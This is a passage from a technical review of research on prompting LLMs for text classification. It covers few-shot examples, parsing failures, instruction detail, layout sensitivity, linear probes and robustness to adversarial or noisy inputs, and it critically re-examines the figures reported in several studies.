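However, the code Dwivedi and Soni print could not have produced these figures. Their first parser goes through the four labels and returns the first one that occurs anywhere in the reply, ignoring case. Their second parser looks for the same labels as whole words and also accepts variants of the fourth, such as "Science & Technology". If the second parser finds "World", "Sports" or "Business" in a reply, the first must find a label there too. The first can fail where the second succeeds only if the reply uses a variant of the fourth label.

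Such variants can't explain the table. With five examples, the second parser recovered at least 148 replies. Only 51 of the 200 articles belong under science/technology, so if all the recovered replies had named that label, at least 97 would have been wrong and an F1 of 0.785 would have been impossible.

The quoted unreadable reply raises the same doubt. It ends with "I would classify this as:" and "World" between asterisks, so the first parser, as printed, would have read it correctly. The 20-token limit should also have cut the reply off before the label, because "World" is the twentieth word and the punctuation before it would normally take several more tokens.

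A parser that accepts only the bare label would fail in the way they describe. They may have run such a parser and printed a different one, in which case the figures could still be right. But the second parser doesn't match its description either. They write that it recognises "Sci/Tech", but the printed search pattern does not.

Even if the second parser found a label in every reply, some of those labels could be wrong. For example, both printed parsers would return "World" for the reply "This is about a World Cup match, so Sports." Dwivedi and Soni report that 62% of the replies with two examples were more than a bare label, and the parser could have picked the wrong word from any of these. They still take the failure rate of 0% as confirmation that the fall to 0.635 with two examples came from the model's sorting. They advise other researchers to keep a sample of raw replies, which would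 show how often the parser picked the wrong word, but they print only one reply themselves.

### When examples produce unusable answers

Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, studied only the classifications that failed. They had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation, such as conspiracy, trolling and impersonation. The model had to reply with a category, a colon and a brief explanation. Because the model chose tokens partly at random, they ran every text six times with each prompt, for a total of 5,400 classifications per prompt. They counted a text as a failure if none of its six replies was valid.

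With the zero-shot prompt, 13 texts failed (1.4%). With two examples per category, 476 failed (52.9%). Madhavan and colleagues describe this as 38 times as many, which is the ratio of the rounded percentages; the ratio of the counts is 37. They attribute 337 of the 476 failures (70.8%) to parsing. In some of these, the model chose a suitable category but wrote "Classification: Conspiracy" instead of starting with "Conspiracy".

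Examples alone don't explain this, because a third prompt had one worked example per category, along with formal definitions and guiding questions, and none of its 44 failures came from parsing. The layout of the examples in the few-shot prompt may have caused the problem. If those examples contained the word "Classification:", the model was copying them. Madhavan and colleagues print only the zero-shot prompt, so readers can't check.

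Some of the responses counted as parsing faults may have been good answers. One text praises Tennessee for leading the country in innovation, and GPT-4 Turbo replied that it contained no manipulation. That is a sensible reading, but the prompt offered no such label, so the text counted as a failure. The zero-shot prompt failed only on 13 texts that drew no response, so the model must have labeled the Tennessee text as some kind of manipulation under that prompt. A team that compared only failure rates would prefer the prompt that produced this wrong label.

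The counting is also not entirely consistent. One case is listed as a failure even though it had the right category in five of its six runs, and by the stated rule a single valid reply should have been enough to avoid this. Madhavan and colleagues' results show that examples can make a model's replies much harder for a program to use. But they don't report accuracy for any of the prompts, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo sorted the texts any worse.

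### What the examples contribute

An example gives the model several kinds of information at once. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried to separate them by spoiling one at a time. Their prompts normally consisted of 16 examples and the new text, without an instruction. They compared the results with those from intact examples:

- Giving each example a random label from the permitted set cost between 0 and 5 percentage points across six models, the largest of which was GPT-3.
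- Replacing the example texts with random sentences from another source usually cost 3 to 16 points. Here and in the next two tests they used two smaller models, GPT-J and MetaICL.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, as it does in an ordinary prompted classifier.
- Giving only the texts, or only the labels, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse.

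The examples therefore helped the models more by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format of text followed by label than by showing which label went with which text. Min and colleagues thought this might also explain why the score rose little after eight examples, since a model can learn the format and the labels from very few.

Wrong labels have a small effect on average, but there are exceptions. On a set of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Making every label wrong lowered its score on classification tasks by nearly 10 points. Wu and colleagues found that the pairing of texts and labels also matters more with more examples. They swapped the words "benign" and "illicit" throughout the examples, so that a correct answer had to use the opposite word. Mistral 7B did poorly at this with fewer than 16 examples, but with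 32 or more it did about as well as with the normal labels. It could do this only by learning the pairing from the examples. Removing the labels from 32 examples was still harmful, as it had been for the older models. Mistral flagged 42% of harmless posts as illicit, up from 8%.

Modern instructions often contain much of the information that older models had to get from examples. In the AG News experiment, the instruction included the list of labels and a request for only the label's name. The examples therefore had less to add, which may be why Gemini and GPT-4o-mini gained so little from them.

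Examples can still help when the form of the answer is guaranteed. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (June 2026), Thieffry and Martinc asked five open models with 9 to 30 billion weights to place texts on difficulty scales, such as school grades. Their software let the models output only permitted labels. The prompts contained zero to three examples per level, and the scales had 3 to 13 levels, so "one-shot" meant 3 to 13 examples.

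One example per level raised the average rank correlation between the models' predicted levels and the true ones from 0.603 to 0.646. The correlation fell slightly to 0.640 with two examples per level and 0.634 with three. The first example per level added 0.080 when models answered immediately, but only 0.016 when reasoning models wrote out their reasoning first. Thieffry and Martinc conclude that examples partly substitute for reasoning.

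This holds mainly for ranking texts. For choosing the exact level, which is closer to what a news classifier does, the gain from the first example was only about 1.3 times as large without reasoning as with it. Further examples also helped. When Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, sorted texts into five age groups without reasoning, its F1 rose from 0.178 with no examples to 0.360 with one example per group, 0.466 with two and 0.543 with three.

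The differences between reasoning models are uncertain. Thieffry and Martinc ran one of them twice on the same 567 texts, with one example per level both times but different hardware and a different limit on prompt length. The two runs disagreed on 23.1% of the labels, and the correlation differed by 0.122, far more than the 0.016 attributed to the first example. On Newsela, a collection of long news articles, the correlation fell with every added example, but a quarter of the articles lost part of their text in at least one prompt because the examples took up too much space.

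### From eight examples to 160

Tang and colleagues call the harm from too many examples "over-prompting". They gave seven models up to 160 examples and asked whether sentences from software specifications described what a system should do or how well it should do it. On the larger of their two datasets, four models, including GPT-4o, did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, got worse from the start. In a task with 12 classes, it began to assign several classes to one sentence, so at least part of its decline came from answers in the wrong format.

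The number of examples may not have caused the decline in the other models. Tang and colleagues chose the examples whose wording was most similar to each new sentence, so the first five are the best matches and a prompt with 160 includes much weaker matches. The curves also come from a single split of the data into examples and test sentences, so small dips may not recur with a different split.

The models needed fewer examples after Tang and colleagues relabelled the 12-class dataset to match the current version of the industry standard that defines the classes. They suggest that the new labels agreed better with what the models had learned in training. This is plausible, because a model needs fewer examples when it already interprets the labels the way the dataset does. But the relabelling also reduced the number of classes from 12 to 9, and an easier task might need fewer examples anyway.

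Wu and colleagues found no general decline as examples were added. They chose examples at random, tried up to 128, and averaged over ten draws. With two labels, most models improved until they had 16 to 32 examples and then levelled off. With 13 labels, they were still improving at 128. How many examples are too many therefore depends on the number of labels as well as the model. These curves exclude the models that were worst at following the format. Wu and colleagues dropped Gemma 2B because up to 58.9% of its replies contained none of the permitted labels, and they dropped another small model from the 13-label task for similar reasons.

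The two-label classifier was also less sensitive to the order of its examples when it had 16 or more. When Wu and colleagues reshuffled the same examples for Mistral 7B, the standard deviation of F1 was 3.1 points with four examples, 4.8 with eight, 1.5 with 16 and 0.6 with 64. With 13 labels, it stayed between 1.3 and about 1.8 points. Of these four sizes, order mattered most at eight examples on the two-label task. Eight was also the largest number Dwivedi and Soni tried, and they tried only one order.

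## The same task with bare and with full instructions

Pecher and colleagues argued in February 2026 that some of the sensitivity researchers have measured may come from prompts that never state the task. They call a prompt underspecified if it gives no instruction and doesn't list the permitted labels. They say several well-known studies used such prompts, including the one in which Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration.

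Here are a bare and a full prompt from their experiment, filled in with an invented review:

```
Two hours I would gladly have back.
All in all, the film was
```

```
Decide whether the sentiment of the sentence is: negative or positive. Choose only one.
Sentence: Two hours I would gladly have back.
Sentiment:
```

A natural continuation of the bare prompt would be "dull" or "a waste of time". "Negative" would be an odd way to finish the sentence, yet the label depends on whether the model gives it a higher probability than "positive". The full prompt includes both words and ends where one of them fits.

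### Ten prompts of each kind

Pecher and colleagues used ten bare and ten full prompts for each of three datasets: SST-2, AG News and MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four answer choices lettered A to D. They took prompts from earlier studies where they could and had GPT-4o draft the rest. They ran three of Meta's Llama models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and read the answers both from label probabilities and from written replies of up to 50 tokens.

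The table shows accuracy in percent, read from label probabilities and averaged over the ten prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets. Each arrow points from the figure for bare prompts to the figure for full prompts.

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69.2 (7.3) → 85.4 (4.3) | 70.4 (5.3) → 62.9 (5.0) | 43.6 (14.4) → 57.0 (0.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 82.6 (5.1) → 77.6 (11.9) | 66.7 (11.0) → 42.9 (7.6) | 37.0 (10.8) → 44.6 (1.4) |
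| Llama 2 13B, base | 75.6 (5.8) → 71.7 (10.1) | 60.5 (7.6) → 49.4 (3.8) | 37.6 (12.3) → 41.6 (2.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 84.8 (4.0) → 93.1 (0.5) | 71.1 (5.0) → 70.4 (3.7) | 51.2 (20.7) → 68.9 (0.7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 83.4 (5.7) → 85.6 (4.3) | 62.9 (9.4) → 50.8 (13.4) | 46.1 (18.0) → 62.9 (0.7) |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 84.3 (5.1) → 89.5 (3.1) | 61.6 (3.8) → 70.4 (1.3) | 45.6 (15.2) → 55.6 (0.8) |

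Full instructions helped every model on the exam questions. These questions are the least like ordinary text classification because "A" stands for a different answer in each one. On film reviews, full instructions helped four of the six models. On news, they lowered accuracy for five of the six, but four of those five also became steadier, with a lower standard deviation.

Pecher and colleagues attribute the poor results on news to the dataset and the models. The wording of the labels is another possible cause. The full prompts call the fourth category "technology", although it also covers science, so a story about a fossil find fits none of the permitted labels well. With these prompts, base Llama 3.1 gave the fourth label an average probability of 0.033, compared with 0.077 to 0.112 for the other three, even though AG News has the same number of articles in each category.

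Written replies depended far more on the instruction. On film reviews, base Llama 3.1 scored 4.1% with bare prompts and 72.7% with full ones, and the instruction-tuned version improved from 14.2% to 91.3%. The base model's standard deviation rose from 3.6 to 21.3 points, but only because nearly all its replies were unusable under every bare prompt.

Even with full instructions, base Llama 2 scored only 0.2% on its written answers, compared with 71.7% when scored by its label probabilities. A base model may answer correctly and then continue the pattern by writing a new sentence and label. If the two labels differ, the parser rejects the reply.

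The comparison of standard deviations doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the bare prompts also vary more in how they end. All ten full prompts for film reviews end in the same two lines, "Sentence:" with the review and then "Sentiment:", and differ only in how they word the instruction. The ten bare prompts end in ten different phrases, such as "my emotional stance is" and "All in all, the film was". The words just before the answer strongly affect the next token, so the bare prompts might have produced more variation even if they had stated the task.

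### Adding examples

Pecher and colleagues also added two examples per class to each prompt. With bare prompts, the examples raised instruction-tuned Llama 3.1's score on film reviews from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut the standard deviation from 4.0 points to 0.4. On news, base Llama 3.1's score rose from 70.4% to 88.6%, above the 62.9% it reached with full instructions and no examples.

Pecher and colleagues' results for bare prompts on film reviews don't support their conclusion that examples give the most consistent benefit of all the remedies they tried. Examples increased the standard deviation for four of the six models, from 7.3 to 20.0 points for base Llama 3.1. The score of base Llama 3.2 fell from 82.6% to 56.6%, close to guessing, and that of its instruction-tuned version fell from 83.4% to 56.3%.

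With full prompts, adding examples changed the results suspiciously little on film reviews and news. On news, base Llama 2 gave the label "world" an average probability of 0.02778 both with no examples and with eight. The probabilities of the other three labels also agreed to within 0.00001, and accuracy went from 49.44% to 49.41%. With bare prompts, the same examples raised the probability of "world" from 0.00003 to 0.042. Several hundred extra words should shift a model's probabilities at least a little, so the most likely explanation is that the examples never reached the model in the full-prompt runs.

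If so, the experiment tested full instructions together with examples only on the exam questions, where the probabilities did change. On those questions, adding examples raised the three base models' scores by about 5 to 16 points. The instruction-tuned versions' scores changed by less than 2 points, and one fell slightly.

### Very small probabilities

The label words were unlikely continuations of the bare prompts. On film reviews, base Llama 3.1 gave "negative" an average probability of 0.006 and "positive" 0.019 with bare prompts, compared with 0.23 and 0.30 with full instructions. On news, all four labels had probabilities below 0.0003 with bare prompts.

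The results partly support Pecher and colleagues' view that comparing very small label probabilities is close to guessing. Among prompts of the same kind, accuracy was higher when the model gave the labels a higher probability. On film reviews, base Llama 3.1 averaged 74.2% accuracy with the bare prompts for which it gave the labels above-average probability, and 61.8% with the other bare prompts. Over all prompts, the correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.76 for Llama 3.1, 0.53 for Llama 3.2 and 0.34 for Llama 2. A developer who can see the probabilities could use them to discard weak prompts without any labelled texts.

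A model can rank the labels correctly even when it gives them very little probability. On news, base Llama 3.1 gave the labels an average probability of 0.00002 with the weaker bare prompts and reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. With the stronger full prompts, it gave them 0.10, about 5,000 times as much, and reached 65.7%.

### Reading the label from inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations of one layer:

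$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \left( w_y^{\top} h_\ell(x) + b_y \right)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for the prompt containing text $x$. For each label $y$, the researcher fits weights $w_y$ and a constant $b_y$ on labelled texts, without changing the language model. If the probe does well on new texts, a weighted sum of that layer's activations is enough to tell the labels apart.

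Pecher and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of layer, prompt, dataset and model, using as many training texts as test texts. Probes on the middle layers reached high accuracy with both bare and full prompts. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and fell almost to chance in the last layers. For Llama 2, accuracy fell much earlier, and it stayed near chance on the exam questions. Pecher and colleagues infer that the models can solve the task internally whatever the prompt, but fail when they have to turn the result into a word.

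The results from the middle layers only partly support the first half of this. A probe learns from labelled texts, so it can pick up any clue in the activations, including single words such as "dull", whether or not the model would use that clue to answer. Such clues could explain why probes on the lower layers already did fairly well on news and film reviews.

The drop in probe accuracy in the last layers is weaker evidence about the model, because it may come from how the researchers fitted the probes. To produce its output, a Llama model rescales the last layer's activations and takes a weighted sum of them for each token. With full instructions, this gave base Llama 3.1 an accuracy of 85.4% on film reviews, so some weights on the last layer do separate the two labels. If a probe reads the same position in the prompt and still scores near guessing, it has missed those weights.

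A developer could also use a probe on the middle layers as the classifier, an approach known as in-context probing. This would avoid the problem of label words that don't fit the prompt, but it requires labelled training texts and access to the model's activations, which commercial services rarely provide.

### Changing only the layout

Other researchers have found large effects from changing a prompt's layout without changing its wording. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on 31 tasks, using one example per prompt and 500 random layouts per task. The researchers then compared pairs of layouts that differed in a single element, such as the capitalisation of a field name. When they accepted a reply only if it began with the exact answer, 24% of these changes moved accuracy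 by at least 5 percentage points. When they instead picked the most probable option, 11% did, so more than half of the large effects depended on how they read the answer, but a substantial number remained.

No single feature of the layout predicted good results. Accuracy often rose after one small change and fell after the next, so improving a layout one element at a time is unlikely to lead to the best one.

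Pecher and colleagues classify both this study and Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) as using bare prompts. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin found that changing the layout changed which method performed best. The experiment by Pecher and colleagues can't show that full instructions would have removed this effect, because their full prompts all had nearly the same layout.

They also list five studies, including one by Errica and colleagues, that gave full instructions and still found large differences between prompts. They add that these studies often made larger changes to the prompt. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey, also says that newer models remain sensitive to phrasing and to the requested output format, but it reports no measurements of its own.

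### A codebook as the prompt

Çelebi and Penczynski tested far more detailed instructions in *Much Ado about Prompting* (*PLOS ONE*, August 2026). They started from three codebooks, the manuals researchers write for people who label texts by hand. One covers whether a player's message in an economics experiment contains a promise. The other two cover how many steps ahead a player reasons about what others will do, in a voting game and in coordination games.

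The minimal prompt described the categories in one line, which makes it comparable to the full prompts of Pecher and colleagues. The longest version contained the whole codebook, with definitions, borderline cases and background on the experiment, and ran to between 1,000 and 1,500 words. Çelebi and Penczynski tried both with and without the codebook's 5 to 21 worked examples. For GPT-5.4, accuracy in percent was:

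| Task | One line | One line and examples | Codebook | Codebook and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2 | 89.8 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| Reasoning, voting game | 47.4 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Reasoning, coordination games | 49.6 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 81.7 |

The codebook made little difference on promises, probably because the model could already recognise them well. It made a large difference when the categories came from a specialised theory. On two of the three tasks, though, a one-line description with examples did as well as the whole codebook with examples. The definitions still mattered for the coordination games, possibly because that codebook supplied only five examples for six levels.

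More detailed instructions could also lower scores. Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 66.2% on promises when it received the codebook without examples. Extra reasoning did not make up for missing definitions either. On the voting game, GPT-5.4 with a one-line prompt lost 11.5 points when it reasoned at length before answering.

Çelebi and Penczynski then put the same text into five layouts, with or without headings, bullet points and other formatting. They compared the standard layout with the other four on each of the three tasks, which gives 12 comparisons per model and prompt length. The table shows in how many of these accuracy changed significantly.

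| Model | One-line prompt | Codebook prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion weights | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

This supports the idea that detailed prompts are less sensitive to layout. It also suggests that stating the task and the labels, as Pecher and colleagues did, isn't enough to make a small model robust to layout. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that larger models are more robust, which fits the two Qwen models but not the two from OpenAI. A layout that helped in one case could hurt in another.

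The test measures only the net change in accuracy, so it misses flips between right and wrong answers that cancel out. Its threshold was also strict. If 40 answers flipped on the 493 messages from the voting game, at least 31 would have to flip in the same direction to meet the threshold, a net shift in accuracy of about 4.5 percentage points.

Other changes to the codebook had little effect on GPT-5.4. Its accuracy did not change significantly when Çelebi and Penczynski added relevant explanations or irrelevant text. Translating the codebook into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point for all four models when the prompt contained no examples. Including examples largely removed the effect of added text on the smaller models but made them occasionally sensitive to the back-translated wording.

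Çelebi and Penczynski recommend that researchers spend their time on definitions, context and examples instead of formatting. Their data support this for the kind of text they studied, which they describe as a best case. Players in an experiment write within fixed rules, and the codebooks rest on formal theory. They also kept only texts that two people had labelled the same way, which removes many of the ambiguous messages whose labels are most likely to flip. They report 82% to 88% agreement with human labels for all four models, but that is GPT-5.4's range. The smallest model scored 68.2% on the coordination games.

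Two other studies differ on how much extra detail helps. *Prompting the Unknown* (2026) proves, within a theoretical model, that responses become less uncertain as the prompt contains more relevant information. A less uncertain classifier can still be wrong, as the results on AG News show. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to get worse after a change of model or wording. But spelling out every requirement did not consistently help, partly because requirements can conflict and models can follow only a limited number of them.

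### From small Llama models to current ones

Pecher and colleagues used Llama models from 2023 and 2024 with 3 to 13 billion weights. These models are useful to study because anyone can read their label probabilities and activations, and compare the base version with the tuned one. In the results, a bare prompt can make a classifier look much less stable than the same model with a stated task. The size of this effect can't be extrapolated to a current commercial model, because the results differ too much even within the Llama family. With the same ten full prompts on film reviews, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and 4.3 for Llama 3.2.

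Bare prompts are also a less realistic test for current models. Developers usually tell these models what they want through a chat interface and read the written reply, so the label rarely depends on the probability of a word that fits the prompt poorly.

The results for GPT-5.4 are better evidence about such models, but they concern layout and wording. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues reordered the examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 changed its label on 18% of the SST-5 texts. Çelebi and Penczynski's test could miss many label changes like these, so GPT-5.4 may be less consistent under new layouts than their results suggest.

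## Judging sentence pairs when the input is altered

A developer can fix the prompt's instruction, layout and examples, but cannot control the texts to be classified. Much of the research on whether examples help with difficult texts uses natural-language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, relates to a second, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise does neither.

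Here is an invented pair, followed by an altered version:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse who called the doctor was late. | The nurse was late. | entailment |
| The nurse who called the doctor was late. | The doctor was late. | neutral |

A model can get the first pair right by predicting "entailment" when the hypothesis shares most of its words with the premise, since such a hypothesis often follows from the premise. The same shortcut wrongly gives "entailment" for the second pair. The words "the doctor was late" occur side by side in the premise, but the nurse was the one who was late. This alteration changes the correct label, so it tests whether a classifier changes its answer when it should.

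He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, used several adversarial test sets, which consist of pairs on which shortcuts fail:

- HANS contains pairs with misleading word overlap, like the one above.
- NaN tests negation, with pairs such as "None of them supported her" and "One of them supported her".
- The stress tests add misspellings, negative words or meaningless phrases.
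- PISP contains pairs that break common patterns between the wording of a hypothesis and its label.
- ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool trained models, in three rounds.

Most of these pairs are not altered copies of pairs in an ordinary test set, so the loss reported below is the difference in accuracy between two sets of texts that may also differ in other ways. A flip rate cannot be calculated from it.

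### Examples that include a reason

A study by He and colleagues tested whether examples help more when each comes with a short reason for its label. They gave five models eight examples each, mostly from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. For a pair about a child doing a skateboard trick and a child eating lunch, the reason might be that nobody can do both at once. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the reasons after seeing one human-written reason per label. When the examples included reasons, the models also wrote a reason for each new pair before labeling it.

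The table shows accuracy in percent for GPT-3.5 and for Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. The last row gives results for Set-BSR, which searches the training data for examples that resemble the new pair and together cover its different aspects. The losses are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Examples | GPT-3.5: SNLI | Adversarial | Loss | Zephyr: SNLI | Adversarial | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
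| Random, no reasons | 71.9 | 61.4 | 10.5 | 67.1 | 57.2 | 9.9 |
| Random, with reasons | 75.5 | 69.8 | 5.6 | 74.2 | 63.7 | 10.5 |
| Similar, no reasons | 77.4 | 59.5 | 17.9 | 79.9 | 59.7 | 20.2 |

For GPT-3.5, the reasons raised accuracy on the adversarial sets and nearly halved the gap between those sets and SNLI. Zephyr's accuracy on the adversarial sets rose by 6.5 points, but its accuracy on SNLI rose slightly more, so the gap did not shrink.

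Similar examples without reasons doubled Zephyr's drop in accuracy from ordinary to adversarial pairs, although they raised its accuracy on both. They lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial sets. A likely cause is that an adversarial pair resembles ordinary pairs with a different label, so the search returns examples that support the shortcut.

He et al. also tried prompting with examples from a different dataset than the one being tested. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on two rounds of ANLI, with examples from either ANLI's own training data or SNLI.

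| Test set | Examples | From ANLI | From SNLI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Without reasons | 62.4 | 52.6 | 9.7 |
| Round 1 | With reasons | 68.5 | 65.0 | 3.5 |
| Round 2 | Without reasons | 51.7 | 43.9 | 7.8 |
| Round 2 | With reasons | 54.4 | 53.2 | 1.2 |

In both rounds, SNLI examples with reasons gave higher accuracy than ANLI examples without them, which is useful for a developer who has no labelled texts of the right kind. On NaN and another adversarial set, though, the source of the examples changed accuracy by less than a point without reasons, and slightly more with them.

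Poor reasons can make a model less accurate than no reasons. When He and colleagues swapped the reasons among the examples so that none matched its pair, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no reasons. ChatGPT wrote longer reasons when it wasn't shown human-written ones first, and these lowered the average accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 60.3% to 48.1%. For Mistral 7B, the average fell from 50.3% to 46.4% with the long reasons but rose to 56.2% when ChatGPT was told to keep them short.

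Reasons written by people lowered the average for three of the five models. These reasons often did little more than repeat the sentence pair, and the models copied this. For the NaN pair above, Zephyr wrote, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her."

### A reason for every label

If a model writes only one reason, it never sets out the case for the other labels. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, proposed a method that makes it do so:

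1. For each of eight labelled pairs, GPT-4o writes a reason for every possible label, including the wrong ones.
2. The prompt shows each pair with its three reasons and then the correct label. An instruction tells the model to explore the reasoning behind all the labels and select the one with the most valid reasoning.
3. For a new pair, the model writes three reasons of its own and then a label.

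For the altered nurse and doctor pair, the reason for "entailment" might be that the premise contains the words "the doctor was late". The reason for "neutral" might be that "was late" describes the nurse, and the doctor may or may not have been late too. The reason for "contradiction" might be that the premise describes only the nurse as late. Writing out all three makes the weakness of the first easier to spot.

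In slightly simplified notation, the rules for one reason and for all reasons are

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid r, x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid r_1, \dots, r_L, x)$$

where $x$ is the new pair, $r$ is a single reason and $r_1, \dots, r_L$ are the reasons for the $L$ labels. The model writes the reasons itself, so a false reason can still lead to a wrong label.

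Honda and Oka tested five models on seven adversarial test sets for inference and one for paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Their method beat both plain examples and single reasons on six to eight of the eight sets, depending on the model.

The next table compares prompting with plain examples to prompting with reasons for every label. It shows average results on HANS, NaN, PISP and the stress tests, the four adversarial sets tested with SNLI examples. The result for plain examples is before each arrow and the result with reasons is after it. The losses are again calculated from unrounded figures.

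| Model | SNLI | Four adversarial sets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 → 90.3 | 80.0 → 83.4 | 10.9 → 6.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 → 82.7 | 81.8 → 82.7 | 8.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 → 84.0 | 75.2 → 81.9 | 12.0 → 2.1 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion weights | 85.5 → 80.5 | 75.3 → 80.2 | 10.2 → 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 59.6 → 66.1 | 67.0 → 72.2 | −7.5 → −6.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro no longer had lower accuracy on adversarial pairs than on ordinary ones, but mainly because its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 7 points. Its accuracy on adversarial pairs rose by less than a point. A developer who looked only at the difference between the two would choose this method and get a worse classifier for ordinary text. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained more accuracy on adversarial pairs than they lost on ordinary ones. The small DeepSeek model did better on the adversarial sets than on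 SNLI, so the adversarial sets must differ from SNLI in more than the features meant to mislead models.

Some of the new errors came from knowledge outside the premise. One premise describes a 1962 film by Rudolph Maté, and the hypothesis is that he began directing in 1960. The correct label is "neutral", because the premise doesn't include when he started. When asked for a reason for every label, GPT-4o wrote that Maté had a long film career before 1960 and answered "contradiction".

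### How much of the gain comes from the examples

Models often do better on difficult questions if they write out their reasoning first, whatever the examples contain. Honda and Oka checked this with GPT-4o on ANLI. Averaged over the three rounds, accuracy was:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight plain examples | 64.4% |
| Thirty-two plain examples | 64.4% |
| Eight plain examples and a request to think step by step | 68.8% |
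| Eight examples with one reason each | 68.2% |
| Eight examples with a reason for every label | 70.9% |

Asking the model to think step by step therefore achieved about two thirds of the method's total gain without any reasons in the examples, and did as well as providing examples with one reason each. Some of the benefit that He and colleagues found may also have come from the model writing a reason before its label, though GPT-3.5 might have needed the examples more than GPT-4o did.

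The examples still helped the model follow the procedure. When Honda and Oka asked GPT-4o to explore the case for each label but gave it only plain examples, accuracy was 68.5%, and the model often wrote general reasoning instead of a reason for each label. The full method's remaining advantage of about 2 points is small compared with the variation between sets of examples, which reached a standard deviation of 4.4 points in one of these tests.

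The full method is also slower and more expensive. On SNLI, the average prompt grew from 366 tokens to 1,240 and the average reply from 3 to 120. Labelling a million pairs with GPT-4o would have cost about $4,300, compared with $900 for plain examples, and would have taken nearly five times as long. The cost would rise further with more labels, since each label needs its own reason.

### Plain examples and noisy examples

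Neither of these studies tests a prompt without examples, so they can show that one kind of example works better than another, but not that including examples makes a classifier more robust.

Studies of other tasks give mixed evidence on plain examples. In *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal query that a computer can run. More examples raised Codex's accuracy on both altered and original sentences, but the originals gained more, so the gap between the two grew.

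This is not a classification result, and the size of the effect may not carry over, because one wrong symbol can spoil a whole query, whereas a classifier only has to pick from a short list. The pattern does occur in classification, though, where similar examples had the same effect on Zephyr. For a developer whose texts are all noisy, higher accuracy on altered text matters most, even if the loss relative to clean text grows. The loss matters more to someone who has tested a classifier on clean text and wants to know how far to trust the score.

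Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, found that noisy examples helped models with noisy questions in reasoning tasks. Results on ANLI from He and colleagues are consistent with this, since examples from the same source as the test pairs worked better there. A developer who expects typing errors, as in hurried clinical notes, could therefore try a few misspelled examples. This would need to be tested on classifiers, because a model that only has to output a label might learn little from misspelled examples. The suggestion does not extend to noise that someone adds to the examples to cause errors.

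### Typing errors, spaces and quotation marks

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) directly compares prompts with and without examples. It applies 15 kinds of alteration to existing test sets, including typing errors, missing small words, extra spaces, paraphrases, and padding with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. All are meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest changes and found only five that had lost essential information. Earlier benchmarks such as PromptRobust (2023) had already combined changes to the structure and style of prompts.

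Six of the test sets, including MMLU, are multiple-choice. These are the closest to classification because the model has to pick one of a few letters.

For open models given no examples, typing errors reduced accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points and quotation marks reduced it by 5 to 22. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o reduced it by about 1 point at most. The typing errors were severe because the default settings gave every word a 50% chance of containing one.

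The table shows accuracy in percent on the original questions and on two altered versions. In each cell, the first figure is for prompts without examples and the second for prompts with examples.

| Model | Original | Typing errors | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 / 77.9 | 74.0 / 59.6 | 76.9 / 70.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 / 76.7 | 70.0 / 67.9 | 62.0 / 49.4 |
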